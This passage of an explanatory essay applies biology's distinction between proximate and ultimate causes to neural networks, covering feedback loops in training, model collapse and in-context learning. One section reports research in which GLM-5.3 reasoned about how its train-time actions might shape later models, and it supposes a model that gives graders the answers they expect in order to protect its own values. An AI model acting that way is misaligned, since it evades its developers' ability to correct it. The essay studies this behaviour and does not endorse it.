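If the difference is 0.5, the slope is 0.125 when p is one half and about 0.005, or about 25 times smaller, when p is 0.01. By contrast, under natural selection, the odds of a variant with a constant advantage grow by the same factor every generation, however rare it is, unless chance eliminates it.

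Because behaviours share weights, rewarding one can still make another more common, even if the second never appears in the samples. Developers can also train the network on written examples of a habit first, so that it sometimes produces the habit during reinforcement learning and can be rewarded for it. But two networks trained with the same reward may end up behaving differently because one of them occasionally checked its arithmetic before reinforcement learning. The reward favoured checking in both networks, so it does not explain why only one of them learned to check.

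In long tasks, the network also helps to determine which situations it learns about. If a programming agent deletes a file early on, it has to work without the file for the rest of that attempt, and it learns from doing so. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes a large-scale system for training the model on long interactions. The system generates attempts and updates the weights separately, which reduces the time that chips sit idle. As a result, the copy of the model that generates an attempt can be slightly older than the copy that learns from it.

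None of this changes the standard if a fixed program does the scoring, because code that passes a set of tests passes them whichever network wrote it. The standard can change when models grade the answers or set the tasks. According to Baseten, a company that hosts models, AI agents turned patterns from real work into training tasks for GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, and the process included a judge agent. If versions of the model being trained do the grading or set the tasks, a change in the model also changes what training rewards.

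A crude example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network gives long answers with probability p and short ones otherwise. An outside grader who prefers short answers will push the network towards them from any starting point. But if the network grades itself, scoring each answer by its current probability of answering in that style, long answers score p and short ones score 1 − p. If p starts at 0.6, long answers score higher, so p rises, which raises their score further, until the network gives only long answers. If p starts at 0.4, the network ends up giving only short ones.

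In both runs the winning style earned more reward at every step because the network already favoured it, so explaining why it won requires explaining where that preference came from. Real graders are more complex, and developers can limit the effect by mixing in tests whose results do not depend on the model.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A deployed model can also alter its future training data by influencing people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, and they write this as

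θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model θₜ.

Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For instance, the model might predict heads with probability 0.5 + θ when the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. (A second kind of coin favours tails to the same degree.) If θ starts at 0, heads come up 70 per cent of the time, and retraining sets θ to 0.2. The new prediction raises the frequency of heads to 74 per cent, so the next round sets θ to 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and θ approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the predicted and true probabilities of heads are both 0.75, so retraining changes nothing. They call such a model performatively stable.

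A stable model does not always have the lowest possible loss. Here its average squared error is 0.1875, but a model with θ at one third would have an error of about 0.183. That model predicts heads with a probability of 83 per cent, while heads come up only 77 per cent of the time. Its overconfidence makes the coin easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the overconfidence adds. Retraining would still change this model, because the data would show that heads come up less often than it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that people collect while using one give no reason to change it.

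Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. An explanation of the final model can then leave out the first model, because it hardly affects the result.

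If the feedback is too strong, retraining may never settle. For example, an app might predict the probability that a road will be jammed, and all drivers might believe it. If the probability is at least one half, they avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they all take it and it jams. Retraining on yesterday's traffic then makes the app's prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) deals with such cases by letting an institution choose at random among several models. The app could choose each day between a prediction of exactly one half and one slightly lower. The road would then be jammed about half the time, and no single prediction would fit those data better than one half.

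These results assume that the same model always produces the same data, but drivers who remember that the app was wrong last week may respond differently to the same predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers another difficulty, which is that a model may learn from its existing users but later serve many more people. In the worst case, the existing users behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the training data make the model look better than it is.

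### When training exploits the loop

Retraining did not find the overconfident model of the coin, although that model had a lower loss. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated when training does find such solutions. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in the data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted.

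In one test, a model must predict two random numbers at each step. Both are zero on average, so zero is the best prediction for the current step. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next step easier. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error.

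Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the step size. With large populations, the learners often made predictions that were less accurate at the time but made later ones easier. Selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had this effect. The loss had not changed, so the objective alone cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

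Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the present reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that learns only from its present reward should therefore defect, and ordinary policy-gradient training produced agents that did. Population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and involves no selection among learners, often did too. In three of five runs, its agents went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Agents tend to repeat their moves, so cooperating usually followed cooperation, which made it look more rewarding than it was. Ordinary training therefore does not guarantee that a model will leave a loop unexploited.

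The researchers also rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that made its environment easier passed the benefit to the next learner. Rotation almost eliminated the behaviour in most versions of both tests, as one would expect if the behaviour was niche construction, which natural selection favours only if the benefits return to the organism or its relatives.

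Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to become more interested in a topic after seeing an article about it, and to leave if they disliked what they saw, so the results are not evidence about real news readers. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The simulation does show that changing the training procedure can increase a model's effect on its users even when the measure of success stays the same.

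### Models trained on the outputs of earlier models

A model can also influence its successors when they are trained on text and images it generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied successive generations of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. Early in this process, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

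The simplest model to collapse is a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Fit one to n measurements, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat. If one estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean, the estimate is on average slightly too small, because that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of

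1 − 1/n

each generation. With two numbers per generation it halves every time. With 100 it falls to 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations, and to 0.7 per cent after 500.

Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as Shumailov and colleagues did. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any one run still goes to zero because each step multiplies it by a random factor. A quantity that is equally likely to grow or shrink by half at each step stays the same on average, but one step of each kind leaves it at 75 per cent of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the typical run collapses.

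Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that for a bell curve the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples in each generation. They also studied a model that records only how often each word occurs. In that model, a word that is missing from one generation's text never returns. A word that occurs ten times in the original text has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and at least a 9.5 per cent chance of surviving 100.

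Their equation for a word's frequency is the same as the textbook model of genetic drift in a population of constant size. No word has an advantage over another, so the process involves no selection. Dickins and Barton would accept drift as an ultimate explanation of the missing words, but Gardner would not, because losing them serves no purpose. Drift is clearly part of how the last model came to be as it is.

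Shumailov and colleagues took a language model with 125 million weights and trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. They then trained each later generation on the previous generation's continuations of the same articles. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models did worse on the original text, but the decline was slight when a random tenth of the original data stayed in each training set.

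In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. They point out that in an earlier version of this experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. They also object that many studies delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do.

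In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models on short children's stories and compared deleting earlier data with keeping it. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss on test stories rose. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of data was not the only reason, because models trained on an equally large collection of only newly generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the old data worked less well for a model that generated faces, whose errors still grew slowly and whose images lost details such as glasses.

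Gerstgrasser and colleagues treated stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as real data. So their experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed set of original data, rather than of human writing in particular.

New data from outside help further. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) consider bell curves fitted to a growing collection of real and generated data that nobody can tell apart. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of the whole collection. The estimates approach the truth if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit. If the batches are all the same size, a constant real share of 1 per cent is enough, and so is a share that falls as 1/log t in round t, but not one that falls as 1/√t. But when most of each batch is generated, progress can be extremely slow, so collecting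 real data or detecting generated data is still worthwhile.

### Traits and descriptions that reach later models

Data generated by a model can carry a trait of that model that nobody can see in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called subliminal learning, in several OpenAI models and one open model, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in another.

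Shared weights help explain such a transfer. In the small network that had inputs A = (1, 0) and B = (0.9, 0.44), training on A alone also raised the output for B to 0.9. If a new network, with both weights starting at 0, is trained only to copy that network's output for B, its own output for A rises to about 0.81. This is most of the first network's response to A, although the new network has never seen A.

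This shows how a transfer is possible, but not how the number sequences carry a fondness for cats. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not publish details of how it trains models for customers, so researchers cannot easily check this explanation for its models. If the explanation is right, the effect may be rare when developers train all of a model's weights.

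Later models also learn from what people write about earlier ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more in tests, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training after pretraining weakened these effects but did not remove them.

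The experiment shows that such text affects behaviour. For the loop to be complete, models' behaviour must also affect what people write about AI. It presumably does, since people write about what chatbots have done, but Tice and colleagues did not test this because they varied the documents themselves. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* makes a broader forecast, as much about developers as about training, that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later ones, even though developers present their guidelines as provisional.

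### Models that reason about their own training

At least one model has reasoned about this influence. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered whether its actions might become training data and so strengthen similar behaviour in later models. Højmark and Newman, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training. The model's reasoning seemed aimed at protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model to keep goals its developers do not want.

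Their evidence comes from transcripts of tests, so it does not show that such reasoning has ever changed how training affected GLM-5.3. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning most likely developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards in one of its own models towards the end of reinforcement learning, and found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

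Suppose a model did act on such reasoning during training. It believes one answer but thinks its graders expect another, and it gives the expected one so that training will not make it less honest.

This strategy could easily backfire. A policy-gradient update normally makes the whole sampled text, including the reasoning, more probable if it earns a good reward. Rewarding the expected answer could therefore strengthen the habit of giving expected answers, which is the opposite of what the model's reasoning was meant to achieve. Testing this would require comparing the model's honesty before and after many such updates.

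### Unrolling the loop

Svensson responded to reciprocal causation by arguing that researchers can break any loop into one-way links. This works well for networks, and the retraining rule of Perdomo and colleagues is already in that form. In the coin example, the answer to the "why" question is that the third model has θ = 0.24 because it learned from data that people produced while using the second model, which had θ = 0.2. The answer to the "how" question is that the third model makes its prediction by adding 0.24 to one half. No model helps to cause its own past, so the two questions stay as separate as they were for the warbler.

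The distinction between proximate and ultimate causes also applies to a model that reasons about training. Its reasoning is a proximate cause of its answer. If training then uses that answer, the reasoning also becomes part of the ultimate explanation of the model that training produces.

But the ultimate explanation of the third model includes what the second one predicted, which is a fact about how the second one worked. Someone who knew only the objective and the original coin would expect θ to be 0.2 in every round. The two questions are therefore still separate, but Mayr's view that one can explain a system's origin without looking at how such systems operate no longer holds.

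A list of links can also fail to explain why a loop ends where it does. If the first coin model has θ = 0.9 instead of 0, the later values are 0.38, 0.276 and 0.255, which again approach 0.25. Every link is different, but the final value is the same because it depends on the strength of the feedback and not on the starting point. With half as much feedback, the models would settle at 0.222, and with none at 0.2, which is the warbler's case. In the self-graded network, the starting point determined the final style, so an explanation of that style has to include it.

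Scholl and Pigliucci wanted to know whether evolution would have gone very differently if the environment had stayed the same. Researchers can seldom test this with earthworms, but they can train a network again without letting it influence its training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues came close to this by keeping the original stories in the training data, and Krueger and colleagues did it by moving learners to new environments. If the result hardly changes, researchers can safely treat the training data as given when they explain the network.

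If it does change, the objective and the final training set are not enough for an ultimate explanation. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock, and the developer's records show that refusals earned more reward. An ultimate explanation must also cover why the model produced refusals that could be rewarded, perhaps because its pretraining text contained conversations in which older chatbots refused. If another model did the grading, the explanation must cover how that model came to grade refusals higher, and how far human judgements or other outside checks constrained its grading.

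## Learning within a single run of a network

Biologists can treat a warbler's parts as fixed while they study its response to a cold front, because evolution is much slower than behaviour. Researchers can usually do the same with a network, because training takes weeks or months and an answer takes seconds. But a language model can also learn a way of solving a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Part of the answer's origin then lies in the same run that produces it.

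This ability is called in-context learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *From Copying to Composition* with new words and endings they invented for each prompt. One prompt defines four endings: -il for small, -or for big, -um for one and -nak for many. It then gives three examples: one small gib is "gib-il-um", many small voks are "vok-il-nak", and one big zud is "zud-or-um". The model has to name many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copied both endings from the big zud would answer "wug-or-um". Of 17 language models, eight clearly preferred the right answer, six the copied one, and three fell in between. The models could not have remembered the right answer from training, because the endings had no such meaning before the prompt.

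### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt is a pair of attention heads. Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, a name that the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and later the text reaches "D", "urs" again. The two heads predict the next token in three steps:

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" now carries a mark showing that it came after "urs".
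2. In a later layer, the other head compares the current token, "urs", with these marks and finds the earlier "leys".
3. The later head raises the probability of the token it has found, so the model predicts "leys".

Researchers call the later head an induction head. It works even on random sequences of tokens, so it does not depend on a memorised list of common phrases. It can also make predictions worse. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" twice, the model gives too little probability to "Potter" when Mrs Potter first appears.

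*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Models with one layer developed neither induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer, nor much in-context learning.

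Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token. One-layer models then learned in context too, and deeper models began to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they called it circumstantial.

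Later work has narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. They removed each kind from 12 models and measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads had about as little effect as removing random heads.

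Yin and Steinhardt's result seems to contradict that of Olsson and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Induction heads help a model predict a long text, and function-vector heads help it work out what task the examples illustrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three models of different designs.

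Many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, so induction might still be a necessary stage. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. They excluded from one model's loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 per cent of the total. After 5,000 steps, this model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference.

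The model with little practice at copying still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as translating words, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. It developed function-vector heads without the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had observed. It also developed a few weak induction heads, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn from examples without any. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind of model.

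Yang and colleagues found a further separation in checkpoints of an open model with seven billion weights. They blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt and measured how its preference between the right answer and the copied one changed. Early in training, the copied ending mattered most. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word in the question that asked for "many" became more important. But the model did not beat chance at choosing among four answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the right answer unaided until about 3.6 trillion. An explanation of "in-context learning" as one ability with one origin would miss most of these differences.

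### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Another proposal is that a transformer learns from its prompt by carrying out gradient descent inside a single run. The simplest case uses linear attention, which leaves out the step where ordinary attention rescales its scores to add up to one.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output that goes with 3. One could fit the rule "output = w × input" by gradient descent, starting at w = 0, with half the average squared error as the loss. The slope of the loss at the start is

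−(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5

With a step size of 0.4, w becomes 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

A linear attention layer can get the same answer without ever calculating w. It multiplies the new input by the input of each example, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It uses these scores to weight the examples' outputs, and then multiplies by a fixed number, here the step size divided by the number of examples:

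0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6

The layer computes the same products as gradient descent, in a different order. If the examples were (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same layer would answer 15, which is again right. If they were (1, 2) and (3, 6), it would answer 12 instead of 6, because the fixed number is too large for those inputs. So training has to find a number that works well for typical prompts.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one linear attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent when the inputs and outputs are lists of numbers. They also trained a layer on many random problems with ten examples each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one such step, even on inputs of a different size from those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives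 a task explanation by showing that a single linear attention layer has no better way to learn from its prompt.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that this is weak evidence about language models. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their layers only on prompts full of examples, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text. The matrices in the proof would also be almost all zeros in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, an open language model, but LLaMa-7B's actual matrices are not.

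Shen and colleagues' best argument is about the order of the examples. Swapping the two examples in the calculation above changes nothing, because the layer adds up their contributions, but reordering the examples in a real language model's prompt often changes its answer. Gradient descent can also depend on order if it processes the examples one at a time, but Shen and colleagues found that LLaMa-7B was considerably more sensitive to order than such methods.

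Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMa-7B's weights on the same examples they had put in its prompt. The two methods led to different probabilities for the next token, and learning from the prompt was usually more accurate. Gradient descent on the weights classified only 42 per cent of news articles correctly with eight examples, and 69 per cent with 512. This is weaker evidence against the proposal by von Oswald and colleagues than it seems, because they proposed that a transformer trains a small model inside itself, not that it imitates training of all its weights. Shen and colleagues also tried training only small parts of LLaMa-7B, but they could not test every part, and they concluded that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

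More recent work supports a weaker equivalence. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer's output as a change to certain weights. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and the examples in a prompt raise that input from 3 to 4.5. The output is 9, just as it would be if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen from 2 to 3. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to later layers and more realistic architectures, and checks it on simple regression problems.

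The equivalence between a prompt and an imagined change in the weights holds for any order of the examples, because the change is defined as whatever reproduces the model's output. Even a misleading prompt has an equivalent change, so the equivalence does not show that the model is reducing any error. Transformers can learn by gradient descent within a run, and small ones do so when researchers train them only to learn within a run, but there is little evidence that language models learn from prompts this way.

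### Why training produces the ability

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. To see why this leads to in-context learning, Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). Each sequence had eight labelled characters, then a ninth that the network had to label. Every kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, three of the first eight characters were of the same kind as the ninth, so the network could instead find the label in the sequence.

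Chan and colleagues then tested the networks on unfamiliar characters. They reassigned two familiar labels at random for each sequence, so the networks had to use the prompt to tell which label belonged to which character. Networks did better on this test when more of their training sequences had been bursty, and when there were more kinds of character, which made each kind rarer. Under the same conditions, they did worse at recalling memorised labels. This makes sense because looking a label up in the prompt is most useful when the item is too rare to memorise but likely to recur soon after it appears, as with names in a story. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* describes the same effects in a minimal network made only of attention layers.

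With most training data, a network acquired one ability at the expense of the other. It kept both when the frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common kind appears a tenth as often as the most common. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this law. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never learned in context, so the architecture's inductive bias was also part of the cause.

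Copying often helps a language model predict the next token. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training text were predictable from an earlier repetition. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports on models with a built-in copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models but contained only four induction heads, compared with the usual 13 to 15. Training seems to build induction heads because copying improves prediction and an ordinary transformer has no other component that does it.

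Practice with a task also matters more than exposure to it. Yang and colleagues gave a small model further training on documents that defined endings and then prompted for them, and it learned to produce forms like "wug-or-nak". Further training on passages that defined a term and later used it did not have this effect. Penalising the heads that favoured copying did not help either, because it weakened the wrong answer without producing the right one.

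A network that has learned to learn from its prompt may later lose the ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with handwritten characters but trained for up to 50 million steps, where Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000. The training loss fell throughout. In-context learning appeared and later faded, and the network came to rely more on memorised labels, even though every sequence contained the information needed to look up the answer.

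Making the networks deeper did not reliably prevent the loss of in-context learning. Adding more kinds of character slowed the loss, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. This pattern is nearly the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later. Language models will not necessarily lose in-context learning, because text contains a long tail of rare words, whereas these networks had one narrow task. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, in-context learning stayed roughly constant after its sudden rise.

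*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines why in-context learning appears at all if the network ends up preferring another strategy. In the two-layer transformer studied, the final strategy combined associations learned in training with copying from the prompt. The network searched the prompt for the label that training had taught it to associate with the character, and copied that label even if the prompt attached it to a different character.

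Both strategies used the second layer to pick out a label in the prompt and copy it, but they used the first layer differently. For in-context learning, the first layer's heads marked each label with the character before it. Later in training, the same heads attended to the label itself, so the second layer selected a label using what the network had memorized. The second layer hardly changed, and its induction heads were still there at the end of training, so anyone who found them in the finished network might well have concluded that it learned in context.

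Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning to appear. Singh and colleagues found that a new network learned very slowly when trained on sequences that only in-context learning could solve, but learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had settled on the mixed strategy. They concluded that in-context learning would appear only if it lowered the loss, lay close to the path towards the final strategy, and formed faster than that strategy.

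They put this into a simple model of training, with the loss

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × (size of a × size of d)²

Here E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which depends on the lists of numbers a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the mixed strategy, which depends on d, b and c. The shared lists b and c stand for the second layer, and the last term penalises the network for having both a and d. If μ is above zero, the loss can reach zero only through the mixed strategy. The list d is longer than a, so it takes longer to learn. In simulations, in-context learning nearly formed and then disappeared, as in the real network.

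Under the model, in-context learning forms first, so it should last if it is as good as the mixed strategy in the long run. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting an exact copy of the final character in the prompt, which is easier to look up than a version in another person's handwriting. In-context learning then persisted, so the path explanation led to a successful prediction. The training objective was the same in both cases.

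### Weights that change during a run

So far, the model has learned from prompts without changing its weights. In test-time training, a program changes the weights by taking gradient steps on data from the current input before the model answers. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the program would change a stored weight from 0 to 2, and the model would then predict 6 for an input of 3. The outcome is the same as with linear attention if the program restores the old weight afterwards, but if it keeps the new one, the next prompt starts from a different network.

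In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences are matters of degree. They describe a model and its training as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own data and its own rate of updating. In a transformer, they assign attention an infinite rate because it responds anew to every token. The feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, are at the other extreme, with a rate of zero once training ends. They also describe pretraining as in-context learning in which the context is the whole training set.

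They treat the optimiser in the same way. Momentum, for instance, is a small memory of past gradients. On this view, the architecture compresses tokens and the optimiser compresses gradients.

Behrouz and colleagues' own design, Hope, covers the middle of the range. Its memory blocks update at different rates, and the slower ones adapt less quickly but retain information for longer. Another component learns how to update itself. They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They would like to end the separation between training and use.

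### Does the distinction collapse or repeat?

One could conclude that the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes no longer applies here, because the same run creates a way of solving a task and uses it. Or one could conclude that the distinction applies again at each timescale, because at any moment the system's state explains what it does next, and its history explains how it came to be in that state.

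Mayr's goose is a precedent for the second view. A gosling follows a particular person because it sees that person and has retained an attachment to them. It has that attachment because the person was the first moving thing it could follow after hatching. It can form such attachments at all because of selection on its ancestors. Mayr called the goose's programme open and did not think that imprinting undermined his distinction. (He would have called imprinting itself proximate, since it happens within one life, but it is what gave the bird its attachment, and in that sense it is the attachment's ultimate cause.)

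The same three kinds of explanation apply to a model that writes "wug-or-nak". Its internal state at that point makes "-nak" probable. It is in that state because the prompt defined "-nak" as the ending that means "many". It can use such definitions because of its training.

This is more than a way of talking only if the state can be separated from the events that produced it, as it often can be in language models. Researchers can extract a function vector from a run with examples of a task and add it to a run without any, and the model then performs the task, so the second run has the state without the events that normally produce it. Yang and colleagues replaced models' internal representation of the word "many" with their representation of "one" from another prompt, and the models often answered as if the question had asked for one.

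Linear attention is a harder case. The layer that answered 6 stored only the examples, not a slope of 2, and it learned and applied the rule in a single sum. "How does it get 6?" and "How did it come to double its input?" have the same answer, so the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes does disappear at this timescale. But the sum does not explain why the layer multiplies by 0.2. That factor comes from training, so the distinction still holds at the timescale of training.

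The distinction between proximate and ultimate causes would collapse in general only if no level stayed fixed long enough to be treated as given. One could test this by freezing each slower level during a run and checking whether the behaviour changes. In today's language models the weights are already frozen during a run, so freezing them would change nothing. In Hope, freezing the slow blocks for one short answer would presumably make little difference, but freezing them for a month would make a large one. The best evidence for a collapse would be a system that rewrote its own learning rule as fast as it applied the rule, so that freezing any part changed the next answer. The system's state at one moment would still determine what it did next, but describing either its mechanism or its history would require following the whole run.

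No evidence on language models comes close to that, so the second reading fits them better. On that reading, someone who asks why a model behaves as it does has to say which state they want explained. In the experiments with handwritten characters, a network might give a character the label 24 because the prompt had just paired them, or because training had. Singh and colleagues could distinguish these causes only by swapping the labels in the prompt and seeing whether the network followed the prompt or its training.

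## What a network was trained for and what it aims at

People often draw conclusions about the inside of a network from its training objective. Some conclude that a language model only predicts the next token, because pretraining rewards nothing else. Some also conclude that a game-playing network rewarded for collecting coins must have coins, or perhaps reward, as its goal. The first inference is about the network's mechanism, and the second is about its proximate goal, which is an outcome that the network represents and steers towards. Both move directly from an ultimate cause to a claim about how the network works now.

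This step often fails for animals. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness. Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behaviour to what a particular situation requires.

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates this with human taste. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods, but today it leads them to ice cream. If taste aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers. The old scarcity explains why people like ice cream, but it doesn't follow that anyone eats ice cream to have more descendants.

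Unlike natural selection, the people who train networks have purposes, which may differ from both what they reward and what the network aims at. A developer who wants working code may reward a model for passing tests and end up with one that aims at neither.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that people who call language models mere next-token predictors confuse levels of explanation. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know, so it builds a brain that learns. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A person can then do a sum by carrying the one without thinking about having children or predicting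 the teacher's next word, although both pressures helped produce the ability.

Like Byrnes, Alexander compares training to development and AI companies to evolution. The computations inside the trained model correspond to the person's arithmetic. His argument doesn't depend on predictive coding being right, since the example of reproduction is enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that thinks about another.

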